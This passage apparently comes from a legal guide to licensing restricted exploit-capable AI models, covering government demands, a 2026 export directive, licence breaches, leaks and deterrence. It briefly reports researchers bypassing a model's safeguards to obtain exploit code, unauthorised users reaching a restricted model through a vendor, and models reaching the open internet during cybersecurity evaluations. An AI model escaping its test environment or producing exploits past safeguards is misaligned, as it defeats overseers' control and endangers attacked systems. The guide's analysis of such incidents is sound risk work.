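Removing names would protect the testing firm less than it would protect an ordinary ChatGPT user, because a map of the bank's network would still be sensitive. The firm should assume that any promise to delete its data is subject to court orders. Zero retention protects the firm better, because there may be no stored data to preserve.

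Discovery extends only to what a party possesses or controls. An API licensee doesn't have the weights, so an opponent who wants them has to seek them from the developer. A licensee with the weights on its own server might have to let an opponent's expert examine them. Courts often restrict inspection of source code to an isolated computer, and a licensor should ask for at least that protection for weights.

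A foreign secrecy law may not help either. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French statute against disclosing evidence didn't stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it.

#### Freedom-of-information requests

A public university or city that accepts a licence may have to release records about its use of the model. In 2025, for example, the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington State released thousands of pages of their staff's ChatGPT conversations in response to records requests.

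The US Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause is useful evidence of that assurance, but an agency can't create an exemption by signing a contract. States have their own public records laws.

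These exemptions fit the licensor's technical documents better than the model's outputs, because the agency's own staff produced the outputs. An exemption for security information may better cover information about an unfixed flaw. The licence should require the public body to tell the licensor about a request and consider the licensor's objections, but the public body should make the decision because it has the legal duty. A journalist may get the prompts under records laws, but those laws don't entitle anyone to use the model.

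#### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, which the Act calls providers. Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and other information needed to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or it is investigating systemic risks. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

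A testing firm in Paris that only uses Mythos is not normally the target of these powers. A licensee can become a provider by heavily modifying a model, but the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The licensor is much more likely to receive the demand, so it should make sure that its promises to licensees about their prompts and results allow it to comply.

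#### Intelligence agencies

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend to overseas subsidiaries. Some emphasise that the law requires cooperation only "in accordance with law", while others doubt that a company could refuse in practice. A licensor can't easily find out who is right, because the companies involved can't discuss their cooperation.

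A duty to give notice is almost useless when the law compels a licensee to share access, so the licensor has to deal with the risk when it chooses its licensees. Anthropic gave legal compulsion as one of its reasons for excluding Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. A licence can also forbid use from particular countries, even by an approved tester who is travelling there.

European licensees may have similar concerns about the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can require an American provider to produce data that it stores abroad. They may therefore be able to obtain a European bank's prompts from an American provider even if the prompts are stored in Europe.

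### Reports that a licence can't prevent

Suppose a tester discovers that the firm is selling Mythos access to a criminal group. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), she isn't liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This applies even if the logs she hands over contain Anthropic's secrets. The provision doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or excuse someone who broke into a system to get the evidence.

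The immunity also protects only individuals, not the firm. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves out this notice can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal trade secrets Act from the person whose agreement lacks it. If a licence requires the firm to get confidentiality promises from its testers, the licensor should supply wording that includes the notice.

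California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to silence employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company.

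SB 53 doesn't cover the testing firm's staff, because the firm doesn't develop such models. They would rely on more general laws, such as section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report suspected violations to public bodies. In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. A licence shouldn't make staff tell the licensor before going to an authority, since that could expose them to the retaliation these laws are meant to prevent.

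### The June 2026 directive

An order can also require a developer to end people's access. The most important example so far began three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

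The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, believed that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

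On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any "foreign person" inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reasons for the order but confirmed that the company would obey it.

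Vetted users regained access first. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For four days, the government therefore allowed some foreign staff to use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This was probably because it could approve a short list of organisations but not the general public.

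Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to screen requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac.

#### The legal basis and the doubts about it

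The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

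Commerce sends this kind of notice in an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict chip exports to particular parties, but had never used one to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. That breadth is hard to reconcile with a provision about military intelligence in named countries.

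The other main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". But a user who sends a prompt receives only an answer and never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat this as a release of the model.

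Commerce's guidance makes its position harder to defend. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In the 2009 opinion, Commerce concluded that a company supplying computing capacity isn't the exporter when its customer exports the results, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. In January 2026 the House also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

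Commerce could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a user who asks enough questions can use the answers to train a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, from which a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code. The rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so the possibility of copying a model probably isn't enough either.

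A better argument for Commerce is that some outputs count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein considers this arguable and the directive's legal framework at least plausible. But the argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous outputs, which was the point in dispute.

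The doubts are much smaller for weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export control. A licensor that plans to send weights to a foreign company, or let a US licensee's foreign staff handle them, should get advice on export controls before delivering them.

The withdrawal didn't resolve these questions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the withdrawal on the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He did not concede that the department had lacked authority, so the department could try the same approach again.

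Congress may provide a clearer basis. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of the House introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would let the government block models it considers unsafe. In November Commerce issued rules on remote access to advanced chips, requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries to identify their end users. These rules cover computing power and not access to models, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but they show that the department is still trying to control technology that foreigners use remotely.

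#### Licensees with foreign staff

Suppose the testing firm had 60 testers in Boston, nine of them neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and eight in Toronto, all Canadian. The directive required a licence only for those nine and the eight in Toronto, but all 68 testers lost access.

If Anthropic had been able to block only those 17, the firm would have had a harder job, because a Canadian tester could still have reached the model through a colleague or an internal tool that sent requests under the firm's key. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every integration that could call the models and check which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could use it. It also advised them to check whether their software switched models automatically, and to record when access stopped and what replaced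 it.

A licensor with a list of named users could ask licensees to record which users count as foreign persons under the export rules, so that it could comply with a similar order without cutting off everyone. This would be much easier for a vetted programme than for a public product with hundreds of millions of users. The firm shouldn't respond by hiring only US citizens, because US law generally prohibits citizenship discrimination in hiring unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The export rules also treat permanent residents and refugees much like citizens.

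One customer, a California company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June because its development team in Canada had lost access. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Legion did not sue Anthropic, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, ending the restriction Legion had challenged.

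A US customer with no foreign staff might have had a better contract claim against Anthropic than Legion did, because the directive didn't forbid Anthropic to serve that customer. Anthropic would have had to argue that nationality was hard to check, or that it had a right to suspend the service. Checking was obviously difficult on the first evening, but after two weeks that would have been a less convincing excuse, particularly for not serving a small group of vetted organisations that Anthropic already knew.

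### Who bears the loss when access stops

When a government order stops an AI service, standard terms usually leave the customer with the loss. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) summarises research by Queen Mary University of London on major AI vendors' terms. The terms often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside a party's control that excuses it from performing. The vendor can then stop the service while the customer still has to pay.

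The table applies some of these common terms to the testing firm. The requests in the last column mostly follow Bristows' suggestions.

| Common term | What it could mean for the firm | What the firm can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A government order is force majeure | It pays for a model it can't use | No charge while access is suspended, or a lower fee if only a weaker model is available |
| The vendor may suspend the service when the law requires it | It loses access in the middle of a test, without warning | Prompt notice, an effort to overcome the problem, and restored access as soon as the law allows |
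| The customer must comply with export law | It has to work out whether its Toronto testers may use the model | The vendor identifies the controls and obtains any permit, and the firm follows the permit's limits on users |
| The vendor may change its list of supported regions | Toronto loses access even without an order | A right to end the contract without penalty |

A promise to make reasonable efforts may achieve less than the firm expects. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), US sanctions threatened to delay the dollar payments a contract required, so the charterer offered to pay in euros. The UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner could refuse and still rely on force majeure, because reasonable efforts didn't include accepting something the contract didn't provide for. If the firm wants a workaround, such as continued service for its US citizens and permanent residents, it should have it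 written into the licence.

A government can also order licensees to stop dealing with a licensor. In early 2026 the Trump administration banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). A licensee with defence contracts should ask for the right to end the licence without penalty if a government forbids it to deal with the licensor, because it might otherwise have to keep paying for a service it can't use.

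Bristows finds that vendors negotiate these points when a deal is large or strategic enough, so the testing firm may have to accept the standard terms. It can still protect itself in its contract with the bank. If it has promised a report by 20 June, that contract should let it finish the work with another model or deliver late when a government suspends the first one.

### A state agency demands the firm's access

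Suppose attackers break into the bank a month after the firm tested it, and the state's financial regulator wants to know whether the firm missed the flaw they used. The regulator subpoenas all the firm's records of the test. It also demands the firm's access to the restricted model so its own examiners can repeat the test.

#### With an API key

The firm should immediately stop any automatic deletion of the test records, tell Anthropic about the subpoena and treat the demand for records separately from the demand for the key. It probably has to produce the prompts, outputs and report, though it can ask for confidential treatment. It has stronger grounds to resist handing over the key, because a power to inspect records doesn't obviously include a right to use another company's service. It could offer to repeat the test under the regulator's supervision, if Anthropic approves, or suggest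 that the regulator apply for its own access.

If a court orders the firm to hand over the key, the firm must do so. Anthropic can still cancel the key if the order binds only the firm, because Anthropic never agreed to serve the regulator. It should cancel the key openly, under the rule it applies to any unapproved user, and tell the court. The examiners then lose access, and the regulator has to seek an order against Anthropic if it still wants it.

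The firm mustn't get around the order by arranging for Anthropic to cancel the key. If it asks for this the night before the key is due, the court could hold the firm in contempt, and perhaps Anthropic too if it knowingly helped. If the order forbids Anthropic to interfere with the access, Anthropic has to obey it or get the court to change it.

Cancelling the key doesn't affect what the regulator can learn from existing records. Anthropic should keep its own copy of the relevant logs once it expects a demand for them, even if it would normally delete them after 30 days. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, and states have their own offences for destroying evidence they are seeking.

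#### With local weights

If the firm holds the weights on its own server, the licensor can end the licence and so remove the firm's permission to use the model, but the file still works and a court can still order the firm to produce it. The licensor can't avoid this by relying on a duty to delete everything when the licence ends, because deleting the file could be a crime once the firm knows that the regulator wants it. Clause [Y] suspends that duty for this reason.

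A remote shut-off also carries legal risk. If the weights run only with a code that the licensor renews each week, the licensor may be able to stop renewing it lawfully, unless an order forbids this. Remotely wiping a copy on the regulator's computers would be much riskier, because it could be both obstruction and unauthorised access to a computer.

The licensor's best option is to ask the court to set conditions before anyone copies the file. The examiners could run the model on the firm's server, disconnected from the internet, and take away only the results they need. If the regulator insists on a copy, the order should name the people who may use it, require encryption and set a date for its return.

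These conditions matter because the licensor may get no compensation if the regulator leaks the file. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not validly removed the states' immunity from damages claims for copyright infringement. States can often raise the same immunity against trade secret claims. The licensor could ask a federal court to order the officials to stop using or sharing the file, or claim that the state had taken its property without compensation. Neither would recover copies that others had already downloaded.

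## When a licensee breaches the terms

Suppose one of the firm's testers lets the bank's contractor use his Mythos access for three weeks. The contractor saves 600 answers, including working exploits for two unpatched flaws in a payment terminal. No law required the tester to share his access, so the firm is in breach even if its managers didn't know.

Anthropic has to discover the breach, cut off the access, find out what the contractor took, warn the people at risk, and then pursue the firm and the contractor. The order matters because the contractor can go on making exploits until his access is cut off, and he may delete the evidence if Anthropic writes to him before securing it.

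### Detecting the breach

A licensor may learn of a breach from its own monitoring, from the licensee, or from an outsider such as a journalist. It can also search stored records for earlier breaches. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a search that identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Anthropic was looking for its models' actions, but a licensor could use the same method to look for other sessions that resemble the contractor's. The licence has to let the licensor keep the records and search them for shared access as well as harmful use.

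The firm may well notice a breach first, because its managers know who is supposed to be working on which job. But if it expects to lose its access for reporting the breach, it will be tempted to deal with it without telling the licensor. OpenAI's cyber addendum requires immediate notice and offers nothing in return. A licence could promise that if the firm promptly reports an accidental breach, the licensor will suspend only the people involved while it reviews the rest. A firm whose managers approved the sharing shouldn't get this protection.

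### Suspending access

The licence should let the licensor suspend access on reasonable suspicion, without notice and before anyone has proved a breach. Investigators sometimes leave a stolen login working so that they can identify the thief, but that is a bad idea with an exploit-writing model, because the contractor's next session could produce a third exploit.

OpenAI's addendum goes further, letting the company take any action it considers necessary for safety "in its sole discretion", including ending access without a refund. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access "if we see activity that violates our policies". Narrowing access is useful because Anthropic could move the firm down to Defense Access while it investigates. But the wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether Anthropic could act on a suspicion raised by a newspaper rather than by anything it has seen in the traffic.

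Even "sole discretion" has limits. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a party using a contractual discretion must act rationally and in good faith, and many US states imply a similar duty. A licensor would easily meet that test if it suspended the firm over an unexplained login, but not if it used the login as a pretext to drop a customer who had criticised it.

The suspension also has to cover every access route and every restricted model. An organisation can link up to ten Google Cloud projects or AWS accounts to Anthropic's programme, so blocking one may leave nine open. Older models are also easy to overlook. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown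 Order*. The government's order named only the two newer models, but after a breach the licensor would want to end the licensee's access to every restricted model.

### Establishing what the recipient has

If Anthropic kept its logs for only the minimum 30 days, it would have to check them within nine days of the contractor's last session to see all three weeks of his use. The logs also can't show which answers he saved or where he sent them. The firm can question the tester and search his messages, so the licence needs an audit clause giving the licensor the right to inspect the licensee's records.

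OpenAI's addendum has no audit clause, but it lets OpenAI demand more documents or assurances before access continues. A licensee has reason to comply as long as it hopes to get its access back. It would have much less reason to help if OpenAI had ended the licence. A licensor should therefore usually suspend access first and terminate the licence once it has the facts. Either way, the licensee's duty to allow audits should continue after termination.

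The firm can fairly object to an audit because its records contain the secrets of every bank it has tested. An independent auditor who reports only on the breach would mostly solve this.

The addendum has no deletion clause either. Under certified deletion, a senior officer confirms in writing that every copy is gone. This is hard to check, but it forces somebody to search properly, and a knowingly false certificate could support a claim for fraud. The auditor should secure a sealed copy before anything is deleted, so that the firm doesn't destroy evidence.

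A clause for these steps could read:

> If the Licensor reasonably suspects that anyone outside the licence has used the Access or received restricted material, it may suspend any or all of the Access without notice. The Licensee must immediately preserve all relevant records. Within [48 hours] it must tell the Licensor, as far as it knows, who used the Access, what they received and where they keep it. It must let an independent auditor, who owes its customers a duty of confidence, inspect the records and question its staff. Once the auditor has secured the evidence, the Licensee must delete the material that the Licensor identifies, unless Clause [Y] lets it keep that material. It must ask every recipient to do the same, and send the Licensor a director-signed list of the deleted files. The Licensor may warn anyone whom the breach puts at risk. If the audit confirms a breach, the Licensee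 must pay for the audit. These duties continue after the licence ends.

### Warning the people at risk

The maker of the payment terminal should hear about the two exploits at once, without waiting for the audit. Anthropic may know about them only from the firm's prompts, which it has probably promised to keep confidential. The clause above therefore lets the licensor warn anyone at risk. Anthropic should also contact any other licensee that employs the same contractor.

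The law also sets some reporting deadlines. If the contractor took personal data from Europe, the organisation responsible for the data usually has 72 hours to tell its regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers that signed it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights. California's SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. A borrowed login might trigger none of these duties, so the licence has to include its own duty to report.

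### Pursuing the licensee

Termination is the simplest remedy because the licensor doesn't need to go to court. Many commercial contracts let a party terminate for a serious breach only after giving the other side 30 days to fix it. A leaked exploit can't be fixed in that way, so the licence should allow immediate termination for onward sharing.

OpenAI's addendum calls false or outdated information in the application a "material breach", but doesn't use that label for sharing access. OpenAI can end programme access either way, but the label could matter if it also wanted to end the firm's ordinary API contract.

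An injunction is worth seeking while the firm or the contractor still has something it could hand over or disclose. A court can grant one within a day or two, sometimes before hearing the other side, though the licensor normally has to promise to compensate the other side if the order proves unjustified. A term stating that a leak would cause harm that money can't repair is useful evidence, but it doesn't bind a US judge. If the licence sends disputes to arbitration, it should still let the parties ask a court for emergency orders.

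#### Indemnity and uncapped liability

Suppose the model had been OpenAI's, and criminals used the contractor's exploits to attack a chain of hospitals. Under the addendum's indemnity, the firm must cover liabilities, damages and costs "payable to a third party" that arise from misuse of the credentials. If the hospitals won $3 million from OpenAI, the firm would have to reimburse OpenAI. The indemnity wouldn't cover the weeks OpenAI's engineers spent investigating or any customers OpenAI lost. If the hospitals couldn't show that OpenAI was liable to them, the firm would owe nothing under the indemnity, however much the hospitals had lost.

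OpenAI could still claim its own losses as ordinary damages for breach of contract, if it could prove them. The addendum lifts the main contract's limits on the customer's liability, so that claim has no cap. It doesn't lift the limits on OpenAI's liability to the customer.

Uncapped liability worries a small firm more than it helps the licensor. A firm with $500,000 in the bank and $5 million of insurance can't pay a $40 million judgment, even if its contract makes it liable for the full amount. Its insurer may also refuse to pay, because many policies exclude deliberate acts or liabilities that a company takes on by contract. The licensor might do better to accept a cap of $5 million and ask for proof that the firm's policy covers this kind of breach.

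#### Agreed damages

The parties can avoid arguments about loss by fixing a sum in advance. English courts won't enforce the sum if it is a penalty, and they used to ask whether it was a genuine estimate of the loss. The Supreme Court relaxed that test in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). Talal El Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in his advertising business and promised not to compete with it. If he broke the promise, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price and could be made to sell his other shares cheaply.

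The court enforced these terms. It held that a term is a penalty only if it imposes a burden out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In *ParkingEye v Beavis*, decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the overstay caused the operator no direct loss.

This rule suits a licensor, which has an obvious interest in keeping a model that can write exploits away from strangers even when it can't show a loss. Against an established firm, a charge of $20,000 for each unapproved user looks more defensible than a charge of $10 million for any breach, including a late email, which doesn't look defensible. US courts are stricter and generally ask whether the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it.

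An agreed sum can also limit what the licensor recovers, because it normally replaces ordinary damages for the same loss. If the $20,000 covers everything, the licensor can't claim more when a breach causes much greater losses. The licence should therefore tie the sum to the cost of investigating and responding to the breach, and let the licensor prove other losses separately.

#### Why money is a poor remedy

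Contract damages compensate the licensor, but the hospitals suffer most of the harm. For the contractor's three weeks, Anthropic might be able to prove a loss of the fee he would have paid for his own access, plus its staff's time. The hospitals could try to sue the firm for negligence, but they would have to show that the attackers used an exploit from those sessions. The attackers might have found the flaw themselves, or bought the exploit from someone who bought it from the contractor. Anthropic's logs can prove that the model wrote an exploit, but not that that copy reached the attackers.

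### Pursuing the recipient

The contractor never accepted the licence, so Anthropic has to rely on claims it can bring against outsiders, mainly under trade secret and computer-access law. Several of these claims depend on what he knew, so Anthropic should send him written notice as soon as it has secured the evidence. The licence can help by requiring the firm to identify him and to enforce any promises that he or the bank made to the firm.

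If Anthropic knew only a username, a US court could let it sue an unnamed defendant and demand the person's details from an internet provider. English courts can similarly order an innocent company that holds the information to disclose it. Neither procedure is much use against someone who registered abroad under a false name.

A settlement may achieve more than a lawsuit. Anthropic could agree not to sue the contractor if he gives a full account of the breach and deletes his files. Anthropic also has some influence over the bank, because the bank may one day want its own access and would then have to explain its part in the breach.

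As of early December 2026, no lawsuit against a vetted licensee for passing on access appears to have become public, and no developer seems to have named a licensee it removed for doing so. Developers may have removed some quietly, since they have little to gain from announcing that they approved the wrong firm.

### The Mythos Preview incident of April 2026

The best-known report of outsiders using a restricted model concerns a supplier. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used Mythos Preview regularly since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. The story relied on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s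 restricted Mythos AI model*.

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic had found no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

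The rest of the account comes from Bloomberg, which reported that the group avoided cybersecurity work and used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation, so it is unclear how many people used the model and when their access ended.

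CBS News describes these vendors as companies that help Anthropic develop its models, so the one involved probably wasn't a Glasswing licensee. If so, even perfect licence terms with licensees such as Apple or JPMorganChase would have made no difference. The Next Web blames the gap between the controls on Anthropic's own systems and those on the vendor's. A licensor therefore needs the same ban, audit right and reporting deadline in its supplier contracts as in its licences.

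A separate allegation followed in June. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said the government had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access with it, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). If the account is right, every customer lost access partly because of an unproven suspicion about one group.

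### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA family of language models to researchers whose applications it approved, for non-commercial use only. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and people began copying the files from one another's computers.

Meta defended its way of releasing the models and said it would keep sharing them with researchers. It also sent copyright takedown notices to websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub. The notices got some pages removed but didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. Meta doesn't appear to have publicly identified or sued whoever leaked the weights.

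Within about another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, criticised Meta's safeguards in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including businesses. The leak had shown how much demand there was, though Meta may have been planning a wider release anyway.

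LLaMA did no obvious large-scale harm, but it was far weaker than the models that developers restrict today. Its leak is better evidence that a licensor can do little once a copy is public than it is of the damage a copy would cause.

### How the risk grows with the number of licensees

Even if each licensee is very unlikely to leak access, a large programme may still have a leak. Suppose every licensee has the same chance, *p*, of a leak in a given year, and the leaks are independent. With *n* licensees, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Nobody has measured *p*, so the two values in the table are assumptions.

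| Assumed yearly chance per licensee | 50 licensees | 200 licensees | 650 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 48% |

Glasswing started with roughly 50 partners, and Outlook Business reports that about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview by June. Google's Fairwind programme had more than 650 partners in September. To keep the yearly chance of any leak below 10% with 200 licensees, each licensee would have to leak less than once every 1,900 years or so, on average.

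The risk of a leak depends on the number of people with access as well as the number of organisations, which is a good argument for seat limits. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the first Glasswing companies probably had access, and that each new member made a leak more likely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes him as saying that it "was bound to happen". If 10,000 people each had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%.

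#### Shared vendors

Licensees don't fail independently if they use the same contractors and IT suppliers. If 200 licensees each had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. In an extreme case, all 200 could leak only if one shared vendor failed. If that vendor had a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance of any leak would drop to 1%, but a failure would expose all 200 licensees. The average number of licensees affected is two a year in both cases.

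A shared vendor usually adds to the licensees' own risks. If each of the 200 licensees has a 0.1% chance of a leak and the vendor has a separate 5% chance, the chance of at least one leak rises from 18% to about 22%. The vendor increases the potential severity of a leak more than its likelihood, because one failure could expose the whole programme instead of a single licensee.

Stan reports that the same outside partner built all four evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet, though these incidents didn't involve shared access. A licence should require each licensee to name the suppliers that can reach the restricted model, so that the licensor can see when many licensees depend on the same supplier.

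#### How long a leak lasts

For weights, what matters is the chance of at least one leak, because a single public copy gives anyone access. For API access, the duration of each leak matters too. If each of 200 licensees had a 1% chance of leaking access each year, there would be two leaks a year on average. If the licensor took two weeks to stop each one, outsiders would have access for about four weeks of the year, compared with two days if it took one day.

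### Whether the terms deter anyone

Sceptics can reasonably call these terms symbolic, because no developer seems to have enforced one in court, victims rarely receive any money, and a careful licensee can disguise other people's use as its own. The people most determined to pass on access may not care about contracts.

The trade in ordinary Claude accounts shows that a signature alone deters very little. Some resellers in China get business contracts by applying through shell companies they have set up abroad, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, which relays other outlets' reports. A shell company has no reputation to lose and no assets to pay damages. An occupant of a Beijing office building said six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an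 Anthropic Gray Market*. However, these accounts require much less vetting than access to Mythos does.

An established firm has more to lose. Suppose the testing firm earns $2 million a year from work that requires Mythos, and the bank offers it $50,000 for the use of a login. If discovery would cost the firm a year of that income, the deal loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 2.5%. Anthropic can impose that loss by withdrawing the firm's access, without having to win a lawsuit.

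The tester who lent his access as a favour doesn't lose the $2 million, and he may not have read the licence. The terms influence him only if the firm trains its staff, checks their accounts and disciplines people who share access. Deterrence therefore works mostly by making the firm supervise its employees, and it does little to prevent honest mistakes.

The case for these terms is fairly strong for API access, even if they deter only some licensees, because they also give the licensor a clear right to cut off those who breach them. That right is useful only if the licensor notices the breach, and the April incident reportedly went on for two weeks. The sceptics are largely right about weights, because the licensor can't switch off a copy once it is public. It has to rely on choosing very few licensees and controlling where they keep the file.

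Licensors could make deterrence more credible by publishing how many licensees they suspend each year and for what kind of breach. They wouldn't have to name anyone, and other licensees would learn that breaking the rule has consequences.
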